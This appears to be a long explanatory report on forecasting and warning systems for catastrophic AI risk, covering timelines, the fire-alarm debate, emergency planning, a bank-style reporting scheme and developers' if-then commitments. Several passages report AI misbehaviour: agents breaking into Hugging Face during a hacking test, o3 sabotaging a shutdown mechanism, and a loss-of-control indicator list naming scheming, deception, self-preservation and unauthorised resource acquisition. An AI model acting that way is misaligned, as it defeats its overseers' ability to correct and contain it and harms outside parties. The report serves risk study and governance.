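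One superforecaster put the chance of extinction at 0.1 per cent. The same forecaster gave a 0.5 per cent chance that, by 2030, AI systems would be keeping large numbers of people from their money, from voting or from moving freely, and would raise the extinction estimate to 10 per cent if that happened. Since 0.5 per cent of 10 per cent is 0.05 per cent, this one event accounted for half of the forecaster's total estimate. If it doesn't happen, the estimate should fall to about 0.05 per cent.

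- Uncertainty now: H(0.001) = 0.0114
- Average uncertainty afterwards: 0.005 × H(0.1) + 0.995 × H(0.0005) = 0.0085
- Value of information: 0.0029, or 25 per cent of the present uncertainty

By comparison, the same forecaster might give AI a 40 per cent chance of passing a hypothetical benchmark, where a pass would raise the estimate from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent. The result is far less predictable, but learning it would remove only about 0.2 per cent of the uncertainty.

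The table shows the average share of uncertainty that some of the study's questions would remove. The experts in the second column were a separate group of 11, most of them very worried about AI, and each answered only some of the questions.

| Event | Superforecasters | Concerned experts |
|---|---|---|
| **AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response is ineffective (by 2050)** | 6.3% | Not asked |
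| **AI keeps many people from money, voting or movement (by 2030)** | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| **Developers shut down an expensive AI that seeks power (by 2050)** | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| **No AI is both highly capable and reliably aligned with human aims (by 2070)** | 0.4% | 14.7% |
| **AI passes a well-known version of the Turing test (by 2030)** | 0.3% | 0.2% |

For the period up to 2030, the superforecasters found the study's questions nine times as informative as popular questions from forecasting websites. This result is encouraging, but it depends heavily on the forecaster in the worked example, who supplied most of the 3.6 per cent in the second row. The other seven averaged about 0.5 per cent. McCaslin and colleagues warn against putting much weight on the rankings.

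The two groups would also watch for different things. The superforecasters, who on average put the chance of extinction at 0.25 per cent, cared most about actual harm, while the experts, who put it at 17 per cent, cared more about whether researchers could align AI. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* similarly found that theoretical arguments seldom persuaded sceptics, who said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would. People who were already worried would relax somewhat if years passed without such a demonstration. A government that wants broad agreement on a trigger should therefore ask both sides in advance what would change their minds.

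However, people may not change their minds as they predict. Between July 2023 and early 2024, two superforecasters roughly quadrupled their estimates, one from 0.1 to 0.4 per cent and the other from 1 to 4.2 per cent. News about AI might explain this, or they may have thought harder about the question. As questions settle in 2030, FRI hopes to check whether forecasters respond as they said they would. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a set of questions on a public forecasting site, lets anyone forecast four of the most informative events and say how each would affect the risk of extinction.

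The interviews and ratings take a lot of work, so it would help if AI models could write the questions. Dai and colleagues tested eight models by asking each for an event that would change the odds in a betting market, then measuring how far prices moved when the event's outcome was settled. The best models only narrowly beat a baseline that used randomly chosen times. More capable models generally did better, so the results may improve quickly. But the method needs a market that responds to news within a day, and it can't be used for bets on human extinction because no market could settle them.

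### Recent forecasts and the events they describe

Forecasts of "AGI", or artificial general intelligence, can differ by decades because forecasters use the term for different events.

| Forecast | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| **Metaculus, July 2026** | One system passes a conversation test, a language test, a school mathematics test and a video game | August 2028 |
| **Metaculus, July 2026** | One system passes harder tests and can also assemble a model car | October 2032 |
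| **FRI expert panel, spring 2026** | Most panellists agree that AI outperforms a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| **Survey of AI researchers, 2023** | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| **The same survey** | Machines could fully automate every occupation | 2116 |

FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts gave the event an 80 per cent chance of happening before 2100. Their median date of 2050 assumes that it happens before 2100. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 40 per cent, half of 80, and would reach 50 per cent only some years later. The superforecasters' median, on the same assumption, was 2047.

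The last two rows differ by 69 years, although a machine that outperforms people at every task should be able to do every job. An earlier survey found a similar gap, with 44 years for every task and 121 for every occupation. Social pressure to sound cautious about jobs may have contributed to the gap. Researchers who were asked about occupations had also just estimated dates for several individual jobs, which might have led them to give an even later date for "all occupations".

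Forecasts for advanced AI have generally moved earlier. The median survey forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasts on Metaculus's AGI questions fell over several years from about 50 years away to about five. They regard the shift across different methods as a real signal, though forecasters who read the same news and each other's estimates can make the same mistake.

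FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) concludes that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its panel is substantially underestimating progress. The panel's 2050 date could still be right, since a model can pass a benchmark long before it can do the job, but anyone using the panel's dates should allow for an earlier arrival.

The AI Futures Project, a Californian nonprofit, erred in the opposite direction. In its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI systems take over AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group found that most of the scenario's descriptive predictions for 2025 were on track, but calculated that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. For example, the group had predicted a score of 85 per cent on a test of software repairs by mid-2025.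 The best Claude model scored 74.5 per cent in August and 80.9 per cent in November.

In the scenario, an AI that outperforms the best human programmers appears in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, that would take about 35 months, until March 2028. This assumes a steady pace, but the scenario's main claim is that progress will accelerate once AI helps with research. The group also graded its own work, and some of its members had expected these events to happen later than they do in the scenario.

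These records suggest that for abilities that can already be measured, such as the time horizon, the trend has often been a better guide than the median expert. Experts are more useful for deciding which abilities would be dangerous, or what a high score means for real work, because no past data connect benchmark scores with disasters. Their judgements are still uncertain, though. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

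### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

Even if experts find good warning signs and watch them, people may not act on them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI safety, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no event before AGI arrives will make it clearly acceptable to treat AGI as near.

"There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, begins with a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported it. A student alone reported the smoke 75 per cent of the time, but only 10 per cent of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored it. Each person saw that the others appeared calm and did not want to seem foolish.

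In Yudkowsky's view, a fire alarm works because everyone hears it and knows that the others hear it too, so anyone can leave without the embarrassment of looking frightened. The alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false.

Yudkowsky expects no clear warning sign for AGI, because people can always argue about what a new achievement means. Even leading researchers may not see a breakthrough coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before he produced one. Yudkowsky cites these cases but doesn't count the times when experts called something distant and were right.

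Yudkowsky also describes a conference panel whose members mostly agreed that AGI was far away. He asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two people answered. One said unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything, and the other said scoring 80 to 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, sentences that take common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. A few months later, the best score on the schemas had jumped to about 70 per cent. Yudkowsky argues that anyone who can say what is impossible within ten years should find the two-year question easy.

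Researchers have said they would be convinced that AGI was near if, for example, they could see how to build it with their present tools or found an AI impressively smart in conversation. Yudkowsky replies that by then AGI would already have arrived or be about to arrive. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes his conclusion that people who wait for certainty will, at best, act too late to help much.

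### Grace's reply

Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, doubts that even real fire alarms work as Yudkowsky describes (Grace 2021). She points to a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which an alarm also rang, but the person sitting with actors still stayed in the room. Alarms often work for other reasons, for example because they wake people up or because a school or employer requires everyone to leave when they ring.

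Grace agrees that fear of embarrassment makes people too slow to react, but she thinks concern usually grows gradually, as evidence accumulates and a few people risk looking foolish. In two cases from the 1970s, concern grew without needing a single event that convinced everybody. A small number of scientists worried about damage to the ozone layer. A 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences supported them, and some countries banned certain uses of the chemicals responsible. Biologists' concern about recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, grew in a similar way before they met at Asilomar in 1975 to discuss safety rules.

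Her most useful point for planners is that people build fire alarms, choosing in advance how much smoke should set off the siren and what everyone should do when it sounds. Someone who writes such a rule long before a fire doesn't look frightened, and people who follow it later don't have to defend their own judgement. A trigger agreed in advance for AI could have the same benefits. If nobody builds one, though, Yudkowsky is still right that people can't count on an alarm.

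### The reaction to the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. The reaction partly tests both arguments. A year earlier, *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, had described the response to previous signs as a "collective shrug" and predicted that each new escape attempt would seem like old news.

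The response in 2026 was stronger than that. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to pace its progress. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, the owner of a rival developer, publicly agreed with him, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026). The Associated Press reported that Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on the dangers later that month. Prominent people could evidently call advanced AI an urgent danger without losing their standing. This supports Grace, especially since Amodei and others had given such warnings for years.

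People still drew different conclusions from the same evidence, as Yudkowsky had expected. By 14 September, according to Axios, President Trump had said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Researchers also still disagreed about how close AGI was.

The attack came close to meeting one of FRI's signs, in which an AI system that cost more than $5 million seeks power, for instance by hacking, and its developers then try to disable it. OpenAI moved to contain its agents. But METR's investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, and forecasters could argue over whether that is power-seeking or whether containing the agents counts as disabling the system. The superforecasters had given this event a 38 per cent chance of happening by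 2050, and the experts 54 per cent.

The reaction can't show whether Yudkowsky or Grace is right about AGI, because both accounts fit a year in which more people spoke up. Yudkowsky allowed that the signs might become so blatant "very soon before the end" that people would feel free to say AGI was perhaps ten years away. Grace expected concern to rise gradually throughout. The two accounts differ on how much time is left. The people who spoke up were mainly politicians and company leaders with interests of their own, so their statements are a poor measure of what the wider public believed.

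*Will there be warning shots?* is more persuasive about what happens after a shock. A shock makes action easier, but what people do depends heavily on which plans are ready. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. After COVID-19, by contrast, governments did not ban the riskiest research on viruses, even though many people suspected a laboratory accident.

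## Proposals to apply planning and warning methods to AI

People tend to use whatever plan is ready after a shock, so several researchers have tried to write better plans for AI in advance, borrowing from civil emergency planning, bank supervision and military warning. Others want developers and governments to be able to slow AI development. These proposals have much less evidence behind them than the methods they draw on, which were developed in response to disasters.

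### Planning by capability

Before COVID-19, British planners prepared for influenza and had little that worked against a different virus. In capability-based planning, planners try to avoid that mistake by identifying abilities that would help in many different emergencies. Fast evacuation helps in a flood, a wildfire or a chemical leak, so a town can decide to pay for it without knowing which will come first.

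Mengesha and colleagues describe two national schemes of this kind. In the mid-2000s, US officials wrote 15 National Planning Scenarios and derived from them the Target Capabilities List, a catalogue of what the country's emergency services should be able to do. Twelve of the 15 scenarios concerned terrorism, which skewed the list, and the scenarios continued to shape it long after the threats had changed. Britain's National Capabilities Assessment tests how well the government could respond to a crisis. In 2026 it covered all 23 of the country's response capabilities.

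Neither scheme has a set of AI scenarios. Britain's risk register treats AI as a chronic risk, which builds up slowly, rather than as a possible emergency. The assessment behind the register also leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring in a year.

To fill the gap, Mengesha and colleagues collected scenarios for four kinds of crisis. For every kind, they chose three questions, each with two possible answers, and looked for a scenario to fit each combination of answers.

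| Kind of crisis | Questions that define the scenarios |
|---|---|
| **Loss of control** | Do few or many people have access to the AI? Is the harm tangible? Has the AI repeatedly improved itself? |
| **Concentration of power** | Does anyone intend the outcome? Does the user have the authority to use the AI this way? Does the AI act without human approval? |
| **Biological threats** | Does anyone intend the outcome? Does the user have the authority? Do few or many people have access? |
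| **Cyberattacks** | Does anyone intend the outcome? Do few or many people have access? Does the AI act without human approval? |

Three such questions give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, so the full grid has 32 places. The library contains 28 or 29 scenarios (the paper gives both numbers). The team wanted variety, so it gave unlikely scenarios the same weight as likely ones. When several scenarios fitted the same place, it chose the most severe.

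### Gates and decision rules

This scheme defines a capability as an action that a government can apply to a target, such as cutting off a model already in use. The team listed 65 capabilities. For each scenario, raters screen each capability with three yes-or-no questions: whether the scenario creates a need for it, whether a competent government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. They then score its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3.

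At the second gate, raters divide the scenario into moments and ask how long the government could wait before the action became less effective or more harmful. Suppose an unreleased model copies itself to rented cloud computers, and four days later the copies have spread to other companies' machines. A government that needs three weeks to obtain the legal power to order a shutdown fails the gate, so it should arrange that power beforehand.

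A government can then rank the capabilities by the share of scenarios in which each satisfies a rule. The rule depends on what the government cares about most.

| Rule | A capability counts in a scenario if it |
|---|---|
| **No regret** | Meets a need, works at least partly, and has no severe side effects |
| **Decisive only** | Changes the course of the crisis without severe side effects |
| **Do no harm** | Works at least partly and costs only money and effort |
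| **No substitute** | Works at least partly, and the response fails without it |
| **Worst case** | Meets the "no substitute" rule in a scenario that threatens human existence |

### What the pilot can show

The team had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and its own members did the rating. The rankings therefore only illustrate what the method could produce. Twelve of the 13 generally needed to be prepared in advance. Raters judged that a government would need a capability it could not improvise in 62 per cent of the ratings for loss of control, compared with 36 per cent for cyberattacks, where existing institutions can do more.

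Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that a government could therefore start on these before settling its attitude to risk. But four of the five rules count any capability that works at least partly, so some of this agreement comes from how the rules are defined. Under the "decisive only" rule, which counts a capability only where it is enough to stop the crisis, mobilising institutions counted in 4 per cent of scenarios and containing a model already in use counted in 32 per cent.

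Some loss-of-control scenarios required up to 12 of the 13 capabilities at once. If better ratings confirm this, a government that has built most of these capabilities may still be unable to respond. Finding out would take a lot of expert time, because one complete set of ratings contains 9,100 judgements, five for each pairing of 65 capabilities with 28 scenarios.

Emergency planners can use past evacuations to judge whether another would work. No such record exists for many of the AI capabilities, and Mengesha and colleagues accept that where a state has never acted, the ratings are informed guesses. Their method also sets no triggers, so it can help a government choose which capabilities to build but not when to fund them.

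The recommendation that is easiest to carry out requires no ratings. Governments could name the institution that will lead in each kind of crisis, and check now that it has working contacts with developers and foreign regulators. Officials built such networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis and COVID-19, when they already needed them. Kerr County's flood also showed how much can depend on whether someone with authority can be reached.

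Public bodies that use AI could prepare on a smaller scale. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes that courts, ministries and regulators decide in advance which incidents or new abilities would make them restrict or suspend a system, and review these rules every three or six months. The scheme should remain usable whether AI progress slows, continues or accelerates, but Xavier has not tested it.

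### A reporting route borrowed from bank supervision

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) focuses more on dangers that build up across several companies at once. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators began to watch for risks that many banks shared, because a bank that looks sound by itself can still fail along with the others. AI developers may share weaknesses too. A jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards, might work on similar models at other companies before any of them has finished its own review.

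Mehta's scheme covers the AI systems that developers use inside their own companies. These are often more capable than the public versions, and most product laws do not apply to them. Anyone who tests such a system, whether an employee, a contractor or a government evaluator, would report dangerous findings to a public coordinator. The coordinator would judge how serious each report is and pass it to one of four expert groups, which deal with cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, and theft or sabotage of models. Each group would have instructions ready, such as how to cut a system off from the network.

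The coordinator would also compare reports from different companies. If the same jailbreak succeeded at two of them within a set period, it would count as a warning about the whole industry. The nuclear industry had no such way to share warnings in 1978, when an engineer's warning about the Davis-Besse incident stayed inside the company that built the reactor.

In the United States, Mehta proposes sending the reports to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, would assess them. Neither agency can legally require such reports, so the scheme would begin as a voluntary pilot.

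### Working through the buffer metrics

Bank regulators require more capital from banks that take more risk. Mehta would similarly require stronger safeguards for riskier AI systems, using three measures. The main one is Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR), which estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. A is the model's autonomy, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with the most autonomous system in the industry. R is its reach, on the same scale, compared with the most widely used system.

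Mehta's example is an imaginary research agent that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train and is used by about 400 staff inside one company. The company has disclosed only part of what the agent can do, so its autonomy could be from 0.55 to 0.85, with a best estimate of 0.70. Its reach is between 0.10 and 0.25, with a best estimate of 0.15. The strictest tier of safeguards starts at an ECAR of 5 × 10²⁵. Mehta works out the first and last rows of the table, and the other two follow from the same figures.

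| Estimates used | A | R | ECAR | Strictest tier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Best estimates** | 0.70 | 0.15 | 3.2 × 10²⁵ | No |
| **High autonomy only** | 0.85 | 0.15 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | No |
| **High reach only** | 0.70 | 0.25 | 5.3 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| **Both high** | 0.85 | 0.25 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

Regulators would use the highest estimates, so a company that reveals less would face stricter rules, which is a sensible incentive to disclose. In this case, though, uncertainty about the agent's reach puts it in the strictest tier. Mehta stresses the company's partial disclosure of the agent's tools, which widens the range for autonomy, but that uncertainty alone would leave the agent below that tier.

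Another measure counts the hours that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, adjusted for their independence and their access to the model:

weighted hours = hours × independence × access, added up over all the testers

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Company staff** | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| **Outside contractors** | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
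| **Government institute** | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| **Total** | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The agent falls well short of the required 1,000 weighted hours. It also scores 0.62, below the required 0.75, on the third measure, which tests whether its safe behaviour holds up under pressure. The company would have to restrict the agent's network access, stop it from changing the company's software, and let outsiders test it before giving it more users or tools.

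All the weights and limits are placeholders, and small choices can reverse the result. If company staff had an independence weight of 0.7 instead of 0.3, the total would be 1,068 hours and the agent would pass. Because autonomy is measured against the industry's leading system, the agent's score also falls when a rival builds something more autonomous, even though the agent has not changed. If its highest autonomy estimate fell from 0.85 to 0.60, its ECAR would drop to 4.5 × 10²⁵ and it would leave the strictest tier just as the industry was becoming more dangerous. Regulators would have to keep lowering the tier's boundary to prevent this.

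### Where banks and AI developers differ

Mehta also wants safeguards to tighten across the industry when AI progress speeds up and to loosen when it slows. The signal would be a Capability Surge Index, based mainly on how fast ECAR is growing at the most important developers. The index would guide safeguards as the credit gap guides bank capital. Economists could check the credit gap against decades of banking crises in many countries, but no comparable set of AI crises exists for testing the new index.

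Capital also absorbs losses when a bank's loans go bad. Testing may reveal a fault in a model, but it absorbs no losses if the model causes harm anyway. Mehta points out other differences. Auditors can check a bank's accounts but have nothing comparable to check for an AI developer, markets do not constantly reprice the developer's risk, and no central bank can step in after a failure. AI can also change within weeks, while credit booms usually last for years.

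Companies would have reasons to manipulate the measures. Banks have made their assets look safer by choosing favourable assumptions, so regulators now limit how far a bank's own calculation can fall below a standard one. Mehta would make AI developers report both their own ECAR and a standard version. The government might also misuse the system, for example by using safety reports to pressure companies it dislikes. Mehta suggests legally limiting how the data can be used and having the coordinator's powers expire unless legislators renew them.

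The worst outcome may be that officials are falsely reassured by precise-looking numbers that nobody has checked. Mehta acknowledges this and proposes testing the system in exercises, such as a simulated theft of a model, to measure how quickly people respond. The reporting route could be useful even if the measures work poorly, because a serious warning can reach other companies without an ECAR attached.

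### An indicator list for loss of control

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) adapts the indicator lists of Cold War intelligence analysts. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly wrote the report for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, after four private discussions with AI developers and researchers. They define loss of control as a situation in which an AI system goes beyond its authorised limits and its operators can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the results. They propose watching for seven kinds of behaviour.

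| Indicator | What the AI system does | What an observer might see |
|---|---|---|
| **Scheming** | Pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate | Missing or invented reasoning |
| **Manipulation** | Exploits vulnerable people or weak oversight | Different behaviour towards users who are easier to influence |
| **Deception** | Creates false beliefs | Answers that differ between tests and real use |
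| **Self-preservation** | Avoids shutdown or correction | A disabled shutdown script |
| **Unauthorised resource acquisition** | Obtains access, computers or help without permission | Unexpected network connections |
| **Goal misgeneralisation** | Competently pursues the wrong goal | Success in training, harm in new situations |
| **Drift** | Becomes less safe over time | Changes to the model that nobody recorded |

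The report separates indicators, the behaviours to watch for, from indications, which are documented cases of them. One indication comes from Palisade Research, a group that studies AI misbehaviour. In its first trials, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs to finish its task. Clearer instructions made this less common but did not eliminate it in every model.

The seriousness of the indications, and where they occur, determine the warning level. There are five levels above a baseline of zero.

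| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| **0** | No indications anywhere |
| **1** | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| **2** | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies finding the same behaviour |
| **3** | Several incidents with a consistent pattern, or two or more indicators together |
| **4** | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, deliberate concealment and measurable harm |
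| **5** | Controls and corrections fail, and harm occurs on a large scale |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues decline to say which level applied in early 2026, but they write that all seven behaviours had already appeared in experiments, research and real use. By their definitions, this means at least Level 2.

Analysts could easily disagree about which level a case belongs to. The Hugging Face break-in might be Level 1 because it happened during a test, or much higher because the agents attacked a real company. The levels also depend on the total number of incidents rather than the number relative to how much agents are used. If ten times as many people use AI agents, there may be ten times as many incidents even though the agents are no worse. Companies that look harder for misbehaviour will also find more of it, just as employers that look harder for workplace injuries find more of them.

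Military analysts know from past wars which steps an attacker can't avoid, but nobody has seen an AI system escape human control permanently, so nobody knows which steps it would have to take. Acquiring resources is probably the best candidate among the seven for an unavoidable step, since an AI system outside its developer's control would need computers to run on. Goal misgeneralisation and drift are weaker signs because they can also occur in an ordinary faulty product, much as trains carrying tanks can be part of an exercise rather than an attack.

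Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recognise that control might be lost in an unforeseen way. They add that dangerous systems may already be in wide use by Level 4 and may act faster than people can respond. A government that waited for Level 4 could therefore make the same mistake as the donors who waited for a famine declaration in Somalia. To avoid this, a government would need to prepare at a lower level, when the evidence is more ambiguous.

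### What happens after the warning

The warning levels do not specify who must act or what they must do. This was already a problem in July 2025, when the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025) found gaps in how governments and developers would handle detection, escalation and containment in such an emergency.

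- **Detection:** Experts disagreed about which abilities could lead to loss of control and what the best warning signs were. Governments relied mostly on developers' own tests, with few outside checks. Anyone could modify an openly available model with little oversight.
- **Escalation:** No clear threshold showed when an incident should become an emergency, and companies' safety policies took different approaches.
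- **Containment:** Firewalls and malware detection might not be enough, especially if the AI system had gained control of substantial resources before anyone noticed.

The Institute for Security and Technology's list helps close the first gap because governments and companies could use the same terms. The second gap remains open. The Korea Times opinion article *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) notes that nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds for extra caution but have no common benchmark.

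Somani and colleagues recommend that developers write and rehearse escalation procedures, and that governments consider making incident reports compulsory. They also want protection for employees who report dangers. These steps make sense even if loss of control is unlikely, since they would help with other serious AI accidents. They wouldn't solve the containment problem, which Somani and colleagues say requires advances in technical AI safety. Mengesha's ratings suggest that governments would find it hardest to improvise in this kind of crisis.

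### Building an ability to slow down

If people might be unable to contain a very capable AI system, they could delay building it until their safeguards improve. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues for slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Amodei expects progress to seem fast even with the slowdown.

Slowing AI development gives people more lead time, even if they respond no faster. The developer in the earlier example had nine months to test its model and install safeguards while the time horizon grew from 21 to 100 hours. If the horizon doubled every eight months instead of four, that growth would take 18 months, leaving nine to spare.

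Some proposals would prepare an option to slow AI development later, which is different from slowing it now. The option consists of agreed rules, inspectors, secure computers and people with authority to order a pause. These proposals include an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" and a September 2026 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki, Jack Clark and others.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training chatbots from human feedback, thinks developers should probably slow down now and use the time to build the security, governance and risk management they would need to stop later. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but spoke only for himself in three lectures in Toronto in November 2026. The third covered transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination.

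Christiano fears that AI systems could take over from human institutions within three years. He would put the chance at about one half if developers built AI as quickly as they could, though he says any such number is a subjective opinion not based on comparable cases. He sees no evidence that progress will slow by itself within four years, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). He told reporters that the incidents so far have done very little harm, but that similar behaviour by much more powerful systems could do irreversible damage (BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*).

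### What a slowdown would cost

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so a delay might lead to many deaths. Some of this harm is avoidable. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) points out that companies could stop building more powerful models while everyone kept using the present ones, which could still do a great deal for science and medicine.

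Whether slowing down is worth the remaining losses depends heavily on how likely an AI takeover is. Suppose that those losses equal 1 per cent of what people would lose in a takeover, and that a slowdown halves the chance of one. Under the cost-loss rule, slowing now is worthwhile if that chance is above 2 per cent. Christiano's estimate is far above this. Superforecasters gave AI a 0.25 per cent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, which is a narrower event than a takeover. For someone who gave a takeover the same chance, slowing now would not be worthwhile.

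That sceptic might still fund the ability to slow down later if the warning signal is good enough. Suppose the signal appears in 80 per cent of cases in which a takeover is coming. If it also appears in 10 per cent of cases in which none is coming, the chance of a takeover after a warning is still just under 2 per cent, so the sceptic would never use the ability and should not fund it. If it appears in only 1 per cent of those cases, a warning raises the chance to 17 per cent, and having the ability ready is worth up to about 9 per cent of the cost of a slowdown. A sceptic therefore has good reason to ask for better warning signs before funding the ability to slow down.

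Delay can also be dangerous. Christiano worries that if a company built a very powerful system and held it back for safety reasons, someone might steal it or the methods behind it. Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) quotes him as saying that leading developers' security is too weak to prevent such theft, and that their risk assessment may not detect when things start to go wrong. This is a strong reason to improve security first, whether or not one favors slowing down.

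### Competition and checking

Many AI leaders say they want a slower pace, but none wants to slow down first. Rodriguez notes that each week a company waits, its rivals can release a better model and take its customers, investors and researchers. Countries have a similar worry, and Christiano accepts that not using AI when others do is risky. As in the laboratory games about climate thresholds, each player can gain by doing a little less than its share.

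A simple example shows how much depends on checking. Suppose two developers each gain 8 if both slow down and 4 if both race. If only one races, it gains 10 and the other gains 1. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both slow down. Now suppose they agree on a penalty of 4 for racing. If inspectors always catch a cheat, cheating yields 6 instead of 8 and the agreement holds. If they catch only a share q of cheats,

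expected gain from cheating = 10 − 4q

This is below 8 only if inspectors catch more than half of the cheats. With a penalty of 10, they would need to catch only a fifth, so harsher penalties can make up for weaker inspection if somebody can enforce them.

The first part of the task may be manageable because computing power is concentrated in two countries. According to the Korea Times, the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and China about 15 per cent, so an agreement between them would cover about 90 per cent. But Christiano also wants a pause in algorithmic improvements. Inspectors can count chips in a data centre much more easily than they can detect a better training method, which a small team could develop without new buildings.

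The article cites one precedent, the November 2024 agreement between China and the United States not to let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons. The agreement shows that rivals can agree on a shared danger, but neither country had to give up much. A slowdown would require both to give up an advantage they badly want.

The Korea Times article calls for a slowdown first, to give governments time to develop ways of detecting secret AI projects. But until those methods exist, nobody can be sure that the others have slowed down. The first slowdown would therefore have to rely partly on trust and partly on cruder checks, such as the outside evaluators whom Amodei wants to place inside AI companies.

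## What AI developers and governments did when warning thresholds were reached

In 2023, some AI developers began publishing if-then commitments to slow down or stop under stated conditions, without waiting for their rivals or a treaty. Between May 2025 and November 2026, several of their models met those conditions or came so close that the developers could not rule it out, so there is now a short record of what the commitments led to.

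### The parts of an if-then commitment

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop if-then commitments, works through an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The threshold is reached when an AI model's advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice. It must also guard the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy, so well that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to steal them. A developer that can't do both should not release the model or even store it, and would probably have to pause development when early signs of this ability appeared.

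The hardest part is testing whether a model could help a novice make a weapon. Nobody can run the most direct test, which would ask novices with basic equipment to make one and compare those who had the model with those who didn't. Researchers can substitute a harmless microbe that is about as difficult to work with, but this is slow and expensive, so most tests use an easier task, such as having the model answer questions about biology. A model that does badly on the easier task probably can't do the dangerous one, but if it does well, the developer knows only that the danger can no longer be ruled out. Karnofsky therefore suggests a safety margin, so that developers start the promised measures when a model appears from tests to be close to having the dangerous ability.

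Someone also has to declare that a model has reached the threshold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. Banks, by contrast, do not set their own countercyclical buffers.

Karnofsky's main argument for such commitments is that people can accept them even if they disagree about when dangerous models will arrive. Anyone who expects such models soon can expect the safeguards soon too, while a skeptic who thinks they will never arrive can expect developers to do little beyond testing. Engineers also learn which safeguards they need to have ready and roughly by when.

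### How the promises changed

METR proposed the first policies of this kind, and Anthropic adopted one in September 2023. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed in December, and Google DeepMind's policy in May 2024. OpenAI promised to release only models that it rated "medium" risk or lower after adding safeguards, and to stop developing any that it still rated "critical". Anthropic promised to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Google made a looser commitment to either put work on hold or add other protections.

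At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made a broader promise not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set in advance, according to *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*.

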